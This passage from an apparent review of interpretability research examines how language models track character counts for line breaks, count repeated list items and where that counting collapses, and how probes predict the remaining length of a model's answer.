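Gurnee and colleagues used the average states to find a plane that separates cases where the next token fits on the line from those where it doesn't. On real text, the plane had an AUC of 0.91, so it ranks a random line end above a random position that isn't one 91% of the time. Some of the plane's errors come from Haiku's predictions of the next word, not from its character count.

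In the aluminum example, the feature that most influences the prediction is active only when the next word is too long for the line. It makes a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Its two main inputs are features for the word "aluminum" and for the approaching end of the line. Other features suppress the line break when a word only just fits. Haiku does not seem to check every possible next word this way and shift probability from all the overlong ones to the line break.

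### Edits and inputs that move the break

Gurnee and colleagues edited Haiku's character count on the aluminum prompt by subtracting the average state for 42 characters and adding the average state for another count. They also adjusted the previous token to match. Editing six dimensions in three early layers was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. Editing the two dimensions for characters remaining also changed its prediction. They tested both edits on this one prompt, whereas the ablations that harmed line-break predictions covered many texts.

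The researchers could also mislead the model by changing only the prompt. Files that list changes to code use "@@" as a marker, and a count may need to restart there. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attend to this marker instead. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt made these heads attend to it and disrupted Haiku's prediction of a line break.

They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had a moderate effect and left a line break as the top prediction, but a few, mostly pairs common in code such as ">>" and "}}", disrupted the prediction much more. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to affect the prediction more. This makes it unlikely that Haiku was merely reacting to nonsense in the text.

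Inserting "@@" also changed Haiku's answers when the researchers asked it directly to compare the lengths of two lines. This suggests that the internal count affects what the model reports about line length, as well as where it breaks lines. Editing the count directly would give stronger evidence, because "@@" could have influenced the answers in some other way.

### The same curve in open models

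Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on it. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same signals in open models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. Pythia-410m predicted 64% of the line breaks, while the much larger GPT-2 XL predicted only 20%. Size alone therefore does not explain the skill, and Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the amount of formatted text in the training data matters more.

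Linear probes recovered the character count in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B with an R² of 0.79 to 0.87. Three dimensions captured 94% to 97% of the variation among these models' average states, while six dimensions captured 95% for Haiku. The figures are not fully comparable, because Haiku was tested on lines of varying width and the other models on lines of a single width. Dictionaries for the Llama and Gemma models also contained features that peaked at particular counts, such as 62 or 69 characters.

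Gemma 3 4B was an exception, as the best probe for its character count had an R² of only 0.49. The Gemma 3 models still predicted 64% to 75% of line breaks, so good line-breaking evidently doesn't require a count that a linear probe can recover accurately.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses its character count to place line breaks. Sinii and Balagansky did not test this in their models. For lines of 150 characters, removing the three main dimensions of the count in one early layer raised the average error in placing breaks from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing three random dimensions had no effect.

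The researchers also tried to improve Llama's line breaking by training it to move its states towards a perfect helix, without rewarding it for breaking lines correctly. Across line widths of up to 300 characters, its average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced it to 4.6.

This result is stronger evidence that the count matters than that the helix does. Training the model to encode the count along a single direction worked nearly as well, with an error of 7.9 characters. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved helix coordinates back into the original model, its error fell to 12.9 characters at best, so most of the benefit must have come from changes elsewhere in the model's state.

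The mechanism behind boundary heads appears in other tasks too. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct write sentences with a given number of words. For targets up to ten words, it almost always wrote exactly the right number. Three attention heads in one layer each responded most at a different distance from the end of the sentence, much like Haiku's boundary heads.

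The same heads appear to work when the model must infer the length. The researchers gave the model random strings of equal length, then replaced its states at the ends of those strings with states from shorter strings. The model then predicted that the next string would be shorter too. Inside the heads, the vectors for the target length and the current position lay on matching curves, with the same ripples as in Haiku.

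Dunefsky and colleagues also searched a large collection of text for places where the layer containing these heads produced a similar output. They found examples near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and cells in text tables, among other places. They selected these examples by hand and did not intervene on them, so it is less certain that the model relies on the heads there.

Other ordered quantities fit the pattern less well. Bassi and Tomar report that bracket depth, the number of brackets currently open, follows a one-dimensional curve in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B. But in Gemma 2 2B, the average states for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, and only depth 0 was clearly different. One dimension would capture most of that variation even if the model barely distinguished the other depths. Their evidence is better for indentation in Python code, which the Gemma models represent in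 two or three dimensions. In Qwen3 4B, some heads substantially change the arrangement of the indentation levels but preserve their order, as Haiku's boundary heads do with the character count.

Chaudhari (2026), in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, followed such a curve as it formed during the training of a small transformer on synthetic text. The curve emerged suddenly, just as the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Before then, removing the dimensions that would later hold the count had no effect. Removing them did more damage as the curve took shape, which is what we would expect if the model came to depend on it.

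The model's weights showed signs of escaping from a saddle point, where training stalls until the weights move in one of the few directions that still reduce the error. Starting with smaller random weights made the transition slower. Chaudhari used a fixed line width, so the model did not have to infer the limit from earlier lines. The experiment helps explain how a model learns to count characters, but not how it learns to compare the count with a changing width.

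### Place cells, boundary cells and number neurons

Gurnee and colleagues compare the count features to place cells, and the features that detect an approaching line end to boundary cells, which fire at particular distances from a wall or other edge. The response curves look alike. Each family of units covers a single quantity with overlapping ranges, and different boundary units respond most strongly at different distances.

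The units are less alike. A place cell is a physical cell, while a count feature is a direction in a dictionary that researchers train to reconstruct each state from as few features as possible. This training favours features that each cover a limited range of counts, because only a few of them need to be active at once. The curve in Haiku's average states does not depend on the dictionary, so it is better evidence about the model than the ten separate peaks.

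Count features respond to wider ranges at larger counts, as number neurons do. Gurnee and colleagues note this similarity but do not fit a logarithmic or any other law to the widths. If the widths followed a logarithmic law, a feature that peaks at 100 characters would cover four times the range of one that peaks at 25.

The open models provide some evidence against a logarithmic scale. Sinii and Balagansky measured how far the average state had turned around its helix at each count. A straight line explained 98% of the variation in angle in Llama and Qwen, and 93% in Gemma 2. If the angle followed the logarithm of the count, a straight line would explain only about 80% of the variation over counts from 1 to 150, or 94% from 20 to 150. The Llama and Qwen results therefore favour even spacing, while the Gemma result is less clear. Sinii and Balagansky did not fit a logarithmic curve, and the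 angle describes only two of the dimensions.

The helix also needs cautious interpretation. In all three models it makes one full turn in about 155 characters, close to the 150-character width of the test lines. This period may come from the analysis, because the main directions of variation in any smoothly changing sequence tend to look like waves whose length depends on the length of the sequence. For counts from 20 to 150, Todd and colleagues found that a helix with this period explained 69% of the variation in Llama's states within the three dimensions they examined. When they extended the range to 300, it explained only 18%, because the curve did not make a second turn.

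Even without a logarithmic scale, features could widen because errors in the model's count build up along the line. The counting heads rely partly on the number of tokens, so each unusually long or short token can add to the error. Researchers plot a feature's average activity against the true count, but the feature responds to the model's estimate. If that estimate is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the feature will seem to respond to a wider range of counts than it does.

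How fast the total error grows depends on whether the token errors cancel out. If they are independent, each with a standard deviation of *e*, the total error after *t* tokens has a standard deviation of *e*√*t*. If a text uses long words throughout, the errors all go in the same direction and the total error grows in proportion to *t*.

| Possible cause of widening | Growth from 25 to 100 characters |
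|---|---|
| Logarithmic scale | 4 times |
| Independent errors in token length | 2 times |
| Tokens consistently longer or shorter than average | 4 times |

Efficient coding could also explain the widening, because large counts are rarer in the training data. A line has to pass its 10th character to reach its 100th, and many lines end in between.

Measuring the widths would not be enough to separate these explanations, because two of the causes in the table predict the same growth. A more decisive experiment would use text made entirely of four-character tokens. The character count would then be exactly four times the token count, so variation in token length could not cause errors. If the features still widened at larger counts, the cause would have to be the scale itself or how the model counts tokens.

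## Counting repeated items, and where it fails

A model can place most line breaks correctly even if its character count is slightly off, but counting how many times "apple" appears in a list requires an exact answer. Models can get this wrong even for short lists. For example, when "apple" appears ten times in a row, Llama 3.2 1B answers "8".

### Why attention loses the count

An attention head returns a weighted average, which carries proportions, not totals. Suppose a text contains *k* copies of an item and *m* other tokens. The head gives each copy a weight of *α* and each other token a weight of *β*, and copies the vectors *v* and *u* from them. Its output is

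(*kαv* + *mβu*) / (*kα* + *mβ*)

Dividing the top and bottom by *m* leaves an expression that depends only on the ratio of *k* to *m*. Five apples among ten tokens therefore produce the same output as 50 among 100. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) uses this property in a proof about counting zeros and ones.

To recover the total, the model has to combine the proportion with the length of the text. If half the tokens in a 100-token text are apples and another head supplies the 1/*n* signal, later layers could in principle compute 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50. But replacing another word with an apple changes the proportion by 0.1 in a text of ten tokens and by only 0.01 in a text of 100. In a list of only apples and commas, about half the tokens are apples at any length, so the model has to get the count from the length alone.

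The model could also keep a running total. Recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time, can add one to a stored total at each step. A transformer processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so it can update a running total only from one layer to the next. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) concludes that a model with *N* layers can count this way only up to about *N*, or a fixed multiple of *N*. Zhang, Cao and You (2024) make a similar argument in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, and show that under ideal assumptions a model could count perfectly by writing out each step.

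Ordinary text adds another difficulty because it contains many kinds of token. If each kind had its own direction in the model's state, at right angles to the others, an average would record each kind's share separately. When the vocabulary is larger than the number of dimensions, the directions have to overlap and the shares interfere with each other. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, proved that exact counting then requires such large weights that training is very unlikely to find them. This matters less for a list of one repeated word, which contains few kinds of token. Yingshan Chang and Yonatan Bisk, also in 2024, argued that transformers need suitable built-in assumptions about position as well to count beyond the lengths in their training data.

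*The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) later proved that transformers can test complex conditions on counts, such as whether one token's count is the square of another's. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. None of these results predicts how far a given commercial model can count.

### Measuring counting capacity

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, measured this for 205 models. Each prompt contained a list such as "a, a, a, a" and asked for the number of items as a single integer. The models could not use tools. Dai and Fan tested each length once, starting from one item, and counted only exact answers as correct.

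Dai and Fan define a model's counting capacity as the longest sequence of identical items that it counts exactly more often than not. The first wrong answer would be a poor measure of the model's limit, because in 284 of the 296 tests the model went on to count at least one longer list correctly. There were more tests than models because they tested many models with reasoning both on and off.

To find it, they try every possible cut between shorter and longer lists. Suppose the model is right at *c*₁ of the *k* lengths below a cut and *c*₂ of the *m* lengths above it, so that its accuracy is *p*₁ = *c*₁/*k* below and *p*₂ = *c*₂/*m* above. The log-likelihood of the results is

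*c*₁ ln *p*₁ + (*k* − *c*₁) ln(1 − *p*₁) + *c*₂ ln *p*₂ + (*m* − *c*₂) ln(1 − *p*₂)

The counting capacity is the cut with the highest value for which *p*₁ is above one half and *p*₂ is below one half. The cut must also fit the data much better than assuming a single accuracy for all lengths.

For example, a model might be right at 48 of the first 50 lengths and one of the next ten. Fitting separate accuracies before and after a cut at 50 gives a log-likelihood of −11.6, compared with −28.6 for a single accuracy. The gain of 17 is well above the required ln 60, or about 4.1, so Dai and Fan would put the limit at 50 unless another cut fitted better.

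The median capacity was 50 items. Claude Opus 4 had the highest, at 627, and Llama 3.2 1B the lowest, at 2. Some models ran out of output tokens before reaching a clear limit, so their results are lower bounds. In all the other tests, the model's answers became mostly wrong far below the planned maximum of 3,000 items.

Capacity has grown much more slowly than context windows. Median capacity rose from 35 items for models released in 2023, of which there were only four, to 56 for models released in 2026. Over the same period, the median context window grew from about 12,000 tokens to a million.

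### A sudden collapse with regular errors

Accuracy stays close to 100% until near the limit, then collapses. Claude Fable 5 was right at least 80% of the time at 313 items but at most 20% of the time at 345. Across the models that Dai and Fan tested repeatedly, this drop typically spanned about a tenth of the model's capacity, although in GPT-5.6 Sol it spanned 43%.

The position of the collapse is fairly stable. When Dai and Fan rescanned the region around the limit five times in nine models, the standard deviation was between 0.7% and 6% of capacity. Scans that started from shorter lists varied more, and a single scan could differ from others of the same model by 20% to 30%. A small difference between two models is therefore weak evidence that their capacities differ.

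The wrong answers are regular enough to identify a model. Dai and Fan tested eight products that a reseller offered under different Claude names. The products gave identical answers at 197 to 205 of 210 lengths, and the operator later confirmed that all eight used the same model.

Many wrong answers are off by a round number. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash made 47 errors, and 32 of them were exactly 100 too low. It made the same mistake when it had to write the number in words, so writing the answer in digits did not cause the error. When asked for only the last digit, it was right in 233 of 240 tests on lists of up to 479 items. However, Gemini reasons before it answers, so it could have lost the hundred then.

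These errors resemble those Levy and Geva found in Llama 3 8B's addition, where most wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. Both kinds of error could come from a code that stores each digit separately, but Dai and Fan found little support for this in six open models. They could often decode the last digit of the count from a model's state, but rotating the part of the state that repeats every ten items almost never changed the answer, and never in the predicted way.

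Other wrong answers are round numbers that models give often, whatever the true count. Beyond their counting limits, models also less often follow the instruction to answer with a single integer, and some copy out the list instead.

### The same list in different symbols

A model's counting capacity can change severalfold with the item or the character between items, which would not happen if its counter worked on abstract items. Dai and Fan tested 16 models on 11 combinations of item and separator, some of which appear in this table.

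| Model | "a" with commas | "α" with commas | "a" with spaces | "a" with section signs (§) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning off | 370 | 96 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 289 | 217 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 189 | 177 | 125 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reasoning on | 89 | 84 | 42 | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 41 | 11 | 17 |

The number of tokens per item explains very little of this. Even so, models that did well with one combination usually did well with the others. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity, and the choice of symbols accounted for 6%. The 77% is high partly because the 16 models differ so much in capacity. Among six open models with similar capacities, differences between models accounted for 39% and the choice of symbols for 30%.

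### Why reasoning often doesn't help

In theory, writing out the steps should remove the limit, but Dai and Fan found that it usually didn't. They compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although the models typically used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Seven models gained more than half their original capacity, while two lost more than a third. Sixteen models had run out of tokens while reasoning, but raising their allowance fourfold increased the overall median gain to only one item.

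A model can easily write down a running total of 40, but in a list of identical items nothing shows which item was the fortieth. To continue, the model has to find its place again, which is as hard as counting from the start. The same models do much better when each step has its own name. Claude Sonnet 5, which has a counting capacity of about 90, could follow a chain of 299 links in which each word pointed to another.

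In 247 of 697 incorrect reasoning traces, the model counted its own copy of the list, or its own numbered sequence, which no longer matched the original. In one trace, the model numbered items up to 1,000 and then wrote that it still had to count the actual list. In 434 of the 697, the final answer did not follow from the visible reasoning, although some providers show only a summary of what the model wrote.

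*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports that reasoning improves counting in long contexts. The two findings are compatible if the items in those contexts are easier to tell apart, because a model can then note which ones it has already counted.

### The internal counter

There is good evidence that models keep a running count within their working range. In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) studied lists of one to nine items, mainly in Qwen2.5 7B. They copied the model's internal state at one item into a short prompt that asked for a count. When the items were identical, the state at the sixth item led the model to answer "6" with a probability of 0.96, and the state at the ninth led it to answer "9" with a probability of 0.84. When the items were all different, the probability for the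 ninth was only 0.12.

The count can also carry over from one list to another. One test copies the states of the last two items in a five-item list over those of the first two items in a six-item list. If the model adds one for each item, the remaining four should bring the total to 5 + 4 = 9, although the second list has only six items. The model's answers followed this pattern closely when the question came before the list, but only weakly when it came after.

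The separators between items are part of the counting mechanism. When Hasani and colleagues replaced the state of every comma with that of the first comma, the probability of the right answer fell by 0.75. This may help explain why changing the separator affects capacity so much. The count can also restart. If two apples are followed by three oranges and then four more apples, the last apple's state represents four, not six.

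In Qwen, small counts became readable after about five layers and a count of nine after about 16. Hasani and colleagues infer that a model's depth limits how far it can count, as the earlier theory suggested. But depth cannot be the main reason some models count further than others. In Dai and Fan's tests, Gemma 4 26B counted to 75 with 30 layers, while Llama 3.3 70B reached only 32 with 80 layers.

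### What happens inside a model past its limit

Dai and Fan trained linear probes to read the count at four depths in six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, using only lengths that the model could count reliably. At the best depth, usually an early one, the probe's rounded prediction matched the true count 69% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Accuracy was 20 to 50 percentage points lower at the last layer.

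They then applied the same probes to lists just past each model's limit. Within the reliable range, the predicted count rises by about one for each extra item. Past the limit, the early-layer prediction rose by only 0.3 to 0.5 per item in five models and by 0.06 in the sixth. In all six models, the last-layer prediction fell as the list grew. The early layers still carry some information about list length, but the probes could no longer recover the exact count at any layer.

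A falling prediction may not mean that the model has lost the information. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents its character count along a curve, and a probe fitted to one stretch of a curve can give falling values where the curve bends back. A probe trained on longer lists might recover more.

To test whether the models use the count, Dai and Fan shifted it at every item in the list, starting from a middle layer. In Gemma 4 26B and two gpt-oss models, the answer moved by 0.2 to 0.5 for each one-item change in the count, while most comparable random edits had little effect. In the other three models, the edit did nothing. Those models may use the count at a layer the researchers did not test, or store it in a form the edit did not affect. Past the limit, the edit had almost no effect in any of the six models.

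Shifting the count at the last token of the prompt did not help either. Copying the whole state from another prompt, however, transferred that prompt's answer, because by the last layers the models have converted the count into a form that selects the digits to write. They use the same form when they copy or look up a number, so this final stage isn't specific to counting.

### Counts that are readable but not delivered

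Some models output the wrong count even when a probe can recover the correct one. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) tested small Llama and Qwen models on lists of repeated words. Given ten apples separated only by spaces, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B output "8", and Llama 3.2 3B output "14". Yet linear probes could predict the number of apples almost perfectly from the internal states of all three models.

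Venkatesh traced the wrong answers to MLPs about 85% to 93% of the way through each network. In Llama 3.2 1B, the leading answer was "12" before one of these MLPs and "8" after it. Venkatesh concludes that the MLP overwrites a correct count, but that is too strong for this model, because the leading answer was already wrong before the MLP. Switching off the MLP also didn't produce the right answer for ten apples.

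The evidence is better in Llama 3.2 3B. The model answered 14 for both ten and eleven apples. Replacing the output of a late MLP with its average from lists of different words changed both answers to 11, which is right for eleven apples and one too high for ten. Putting commas between the words corrected the answer for ten apples.

The probe results are less convincing than they look because the lists contained only one repeated word, so the number of apples was also the length of the list. Chi and colleagues showed that a probe can estimate position even in an untrained transformer. A probe that predicts the number of apples may therefore be detecting the length of the list rather than a count the model has computed.

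Dai and Fan separated the number of target items from the total length of the list by mixing the targets with other items. Probes could read the two quantities along almost independent directions. The models' own answers were right only 10% to 48% of the time, even at counts they handled easily in uniform lists. In three of the six models, the probe found the exact count more often than the model did.

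Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, found a similar gap when models count the letters in a word. At the word's last token, their probes were more than 80% accurate for most layers, even for words not seen in training. Their accuracy was lower at the prompt's last token, where the model has to answer. The models themselves did little better than chance, and some nearly always answered "1".

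Datta and colleagues also report that the final layers suppress the correct answer. In Qwen2.5 3B, the last two layers widened the gap in probability between the model's wrong answer and the correct one by about 20 percentage points. But the analysis included only questions the model got wrong, so the wrong answer had to end up more probable. A better test would be to switch off these layers and check whether the answers improve.

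Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, attributes the failure to a mismatch between the direction that carries the count and the directions that produce digits. Retraining only the part of the output layer that produces digits did not fix the answers in ordinary text generation. Adjusting the attention layers raised accuracy to 83%, which suggests that the error arises before the output layer.

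These studies agree that a count can be decoded from a model even when its answer is wrong, and that part of the problem is getting the count to the output. They disagree about where the failure occurs. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) argues against a single cause, and the evidence supports this. Small models miscount ten apples even though a probe can identify the number, whereas the larger models Dai and Fan examined seem to lose the exact number somewhere between 30 and 100 items. Better routing to the output might fix the first kind of failure, but not the second if the exact number is already lost.

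### How this differs from animals and people

Because the errors in animals' and people's estimates grow roughly in proportion to the number, exact answers soon become rare. If someone's estimates of *n* items have a standard deviation of *wn*, and they round each one to the nearest whole number, the chance of an exact answer is

2Φ(0.5 / *wn*) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *w* = 0.2, and ignoring subitizing, accuracy falls to 80% at about two items and to 20% at about ten. Changing *w* moves both points but not their ratio, so accuracy always takes a fivefold increase in number to fall from 80% to 20%.

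Claude Fable 5 goes through the same drop between 313 and 345 items, an increase of only 10%. Random noise could produce this only if its standard deviation grew with about the 17th power of the number of items, so gradually growing error is a very poor explanation for the collapse.

People's estimation errors also differ from a model's counting errors. Someone who glances at 300 dots might guess 270 or 340, but has no particular reason to be off by exactly 100. Below its limit, a model is more like a person counting aloud, who can get an exact total for far more items than anyone could judge exactly at a glance. But a person can point to each item or make marks on paper, so they have no comparable limit.

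Inside the models, the count looks more like a biological estimate. In Qwen2.5 7B, Hasani and colleagues found that the states for larger counts were closer together, as on a compressed scale. In Dai and Fan's early-layer probes, the most common error on a count's last digit was often a neighbouring digit. A model may produce exact answers from an approximate internal count as long as the states for neighbouring counts are far enough apart, then fail when they are not. Accuracy would then collapse more sharply than the internal count loses precision, but nobody has shown that this happens.

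"Saturation", in which a response levels off, doesn't describe the collapse well. Llama 3.2 1B's answers come close, staying at "8" as the list grows to about 30 items, but its internal state keeps changing with the length of the list. In larger models, the early-layer signal mostly continues to rise, and the last-layer signal reverses instead of levelling off. Gemini's answers also keep rising, since an answer that is always 100 too low still grows with the list.

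### Does counting predict how long a task a model can complete?

Dai and Fan chose counting because they think it tests a more general ability, which they call task modelling. Task modelling means maintaining a summary of a task. The summary changes with every step, and no single token records it. An agent on a long project might need this ability to keep track of everything it has tried.

They compared counting capacity with results on 66 benchmarks. It was most strongly linked to time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Across 24 models, the correlation was 0.74 after controlling for general capability, and it remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of benchmarks.

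It is less clear whether counting capacity helps predict a new model's time horizon. When Dai and Fan predicted the horizons of each company's models from other companies' models, adding counting capacity raised R² from 0.81 to 0.90. But with so few models, this gain was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.24 to 0.30.

Other results suggest that any shared ability is fairly narrow. With reasoning off, models with a higher counting capacity could track objects through more swaps, but most of this correlation came from differences between companies' models. With reasoning on, the typical number of swaps models could track rose more than fourfold, while their counting capacity barely changed. Across three successive versions of Claude Opus, counting capacity fell from 622 to 133 while scores on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract grid puzzles, rose.

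A more direct test is to make a model count while it does another task. Claude Sonnet 5's average capacity fell from 95 to 63 when it also had to follow a chain of links. Gemini 3.7 Flash didn't count as far while working on a grid puzzle, but the drop wasn't clearly larger than with a control text of the same length. A third task seemed to reduce both models' capacity when Dai and Fan ran the test once, but the effect disappeared when they repeated it five times.

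Dai and Fan say they have not shown that counting is either necessary or sufficient for long tasks. They also point out that agents can usually write notes, so it is unclear why an ability that works without notes should matter. An agent may have to take in all its notes at once before each step, and the same capacity may limit how many it can use. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same task with notes of different lengths.

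## Predicting how much of an answer remains

Unlike counting characters or apples in existing text, predicting remaining length means forecasting when the model will end its answer, which may be long before its token budget runs out. Merzouk and colleagues include the token that ends the answer in the total length *T*, so the remaining length *r* = *T* − *t* reaches zero exactly when the model stops by itself.

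Models usually end their answers at a sensible point, but they could do this without predicting the length. At each token, a model only has to set the probability of stopping now. If that probability were always 1 in 200, answers would average 200 tokens, but the model's internal states would contain no information about how long a particular answer would be. A model could also stop when it detects that it has answered the question, without having predicted when that would happen. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) argues that if a model can determine when to stop, its internal states must contain signals about the eventual length, but these two examples show that they need not.

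Engineers began predicting answer length because a server that handles many requests has to reserve memory for each one and decide which to run first. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) describes how the methods developed. In 2023, a system called S³ used a small separate language model to sort prompts into groups by expected answer length. Later systems, such as TRAIL, read the internal states of the model writing the answer and revised the estimate as it went along. *OUTLETS* (2026) likewise separates static predictions, made before the first token, from dynamic ones that also use the answer so far. A scheduler can use these predictions whether the model itself represents the length or the predictor works it out.

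### Linear probes for remaining length

Merzouk and colleagues used linear probes, which can compute less on their own. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B on seven datasets, and Mistral-7B on all of them except TriviaQA. Five of the datasets contain ordinary questions. In the other two, the prompt gives a number for the model to count up to or down from, which fixes the length of the answer.

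One probe reads the state at the last token of the prompt and predicts the answer's total length. Counting down from that prediction gives an estimate of the remaining length at every later token. If the probe predicts 240 tokens and the answer has 200, every estimate is 40 tokens too high. Another probe reads the state at each token of the answer and makes a new prediction. It can correct earlier mistakes, but it doesn't receive the number of tokens so far. The baseline always predicts the dataset's median remaining length, which has the lowest average absolute error of any constant prediction.

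This table shows the average errors for Llama, in tokens.

| Dataset | Constant guess | Countdown from the prompt | Per-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 70 | 44 | 37 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 151 | 123 | 110 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice with reasoning) | 172 | 123 | 124 |
| OpenThoughts-1k (long reasoning) | 188 | 129 | 131 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 61 | 61 | 50 |
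| Counting up | 118 | 30 | 34 |
| Counting down | 118 | 5 | 4 |

On GSM8K, where Llama's answers average about 230 tokens, the countdown cuts the error from 70 tokens to 44. Part of that gain comes from knowing how many tokens have passed. Counting down from the median answer length would probably give an error of about 60, so the drop from 60 to 44 comes from the model's state at the end of the prompt. The further drop to 37 shows that later states contain information about the remaining length that the probe could not get from the prompt.

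The per-token probe had a lower error than the constant guess in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. Its error was more than one token lower than the countdown's in 13 combinations and more than one token higher in five. The countdown has an advantage because it starts with an exact count of the tokens so far, which the probe has to recover from the model's state. In a single run with the larger Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, the probe's error was 33 tokens, compared with 86 for the constant guess.

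The probe's low error for counting down may reflect the number the model is about to write more than any estimate of length. At the end of the prompt, the probe's error for the total length of Llama's answer was 5 tokens for counting down but 30 for counting up, although both prompts contain the number that fixes the length. A model has to write that number first when counting down, so its state must already contain it, but it starts with 0 when counting up.

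### Transfer between datasets

If a probe has only learned how long the answers in its training data tend to be, it should fail on other data. Merzouk and colleagues trained probes on one dataset, tested them on another, and counted a success whenever the probe beat the constant guess for the new dataset. Probes trained on ordinary questions succeeded in 29 of 44 cases, including 10 of 18 tests on counting tasks. Probes trained on counting succeeded in only 2 of 28, both from counting up to counting down. Merzouk and colleagues suggest that a probe trained on counting can use any direction that tracks the number in the prompt, whereas a probe trained on ordinary questions needs one that works for many kinds of prompt.

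A probe can meet this standard and still predict poorly. On the counting-down task, the Llama probe trained on OpenThoughts-1k had an error of 101 tokens, compared with 118 for the constant guess and 4 for a probe trained on that task. On GSM8K, the OpenThoughts-1k probe had an error of 108 tokens, much worse than the constant guess.

Some of these failures may be errors of scale. A probe could rank the remaining lengths correctly but overestimate them all. When Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) predicted total answer length from the prompt in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, their probes became less accurate on a new set of instructions, but the predictions still correlated strongly with the true lengths. Merzouk and colleagues report only errors, so it is unclear whether their probes' predictions also stayed correlated with the true lengths.

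### What else could explain the predictions

The wording of a question helps predict how long its answer will be. Merzouk and colleagues fitted a regression that used only the length of each GSM8K prompt and the words in it. It predicted total length with an error of 50.5 tokens, compared with 58.7 for the constant guess and 42.3 for the probe. The regression thus achieved half of the probe's improvement over the constant guess without access to the model's state.

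Repeated answers to the same question differed by about 35 tokens, so the error could fall from 58.7 to about 35 tokens at best. The probe achieves 69% of that reduction and the regression achieves 34%, so using the state adds a substantial part of the possible improvement.

Merzouk and colleagues also reply that a fixed prediction from the prompt can't explain why the estimate improves during the answer. That is true, but a regression could also use the answer's words, since phrases such as "Therefore, the answer is" mostly come near the end. In Qwen3-4B, a probe that read only the model's initial representation of the current token did far worse than one that read every layer, so the current token alone doesn't explain the estimate's accuracy. They did not test a regression on the last few sentences and the number of tokens so far, which would be a harder baseline.

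Merzouk and colleagues also stopped generation at 1,024 tokens and discarded every answer that had not ended by then, because its true length was unknown. Treating 1,024 as the length would have trained the probes to underestimate. For Llama, this removed fewer than 0.5% of GSM8K answers, so it barely affects the main case. But it removed 16% of the test answers for MATH and 31% for OpenThoughts-1k. The experiments therefore can't show whether a model's state indicates that an answer will be unusually long, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

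### The jump at "Wait"

The per-token probe's estimate can rise if the model changes course, whereas a countdown can only fall. Merzouk and colleagues looked for such increases in 1,287 GSM8K answers from Qwen3-4B, which contained the token "Wait" 55 times. Llama's answers in this test never contained it. On average, the estimate rose by 73 tokens at "Wait" and fell by 0.7 at comparison tokens from similar positions in answers with similar errors. "Wait" had the largest average rise of the 7,938 kinds of token in the answers.

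The probe may have learned that a lot of text usually follows "Wait", in which case its estimate would jump whenever the word appears, even if the model had not reassessed the work ahead. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, because they compared "Wait" with different words. A better test would compare instances of "Wait" with each other and check whether larger jumps precede longer continuations. It would also need more accurate estimates, since 53 of the 55 instances came from the quarter of answers where the probe was least accurate.

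### Does a model plan the length of its answer?

Dong and colleagues interpret such predictions as evidence that models plan their responses. They trained small nonlinear probes on the states of eight open models at the end of the prompt. The probes predicted properties of the coming answer, including its length, the number of reasoning steps and which animal would appear in a story. The predicted lengths correlated strongly with the true lengths in models trained to follow instructions and more weakly in base models, which lack that training.

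Dong and colleagues say a model is planning if a probe of its internal states makes non-trivial predictions about its answer, so by "planning" they mean only that the information can be decoded. If a question calls for a one-word answer, the length is predictable whether or not the model has planned anything. They leave open whether the states they probed influence the answer, and Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" for their own results.

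Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their answers. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths. Most of the instruction-trained models did slightly better, but still far worse than the probes. This suggests that models can't report much of the length information in their states, but the comparison may exaggerate the gap. The probes were trained on answers of known length, while the instruction-trained models received no examples. Dong and colleagues also scored each estimate against an earlier answer, written when the model was asked only the question, rather than the answer it wrote after estimating.

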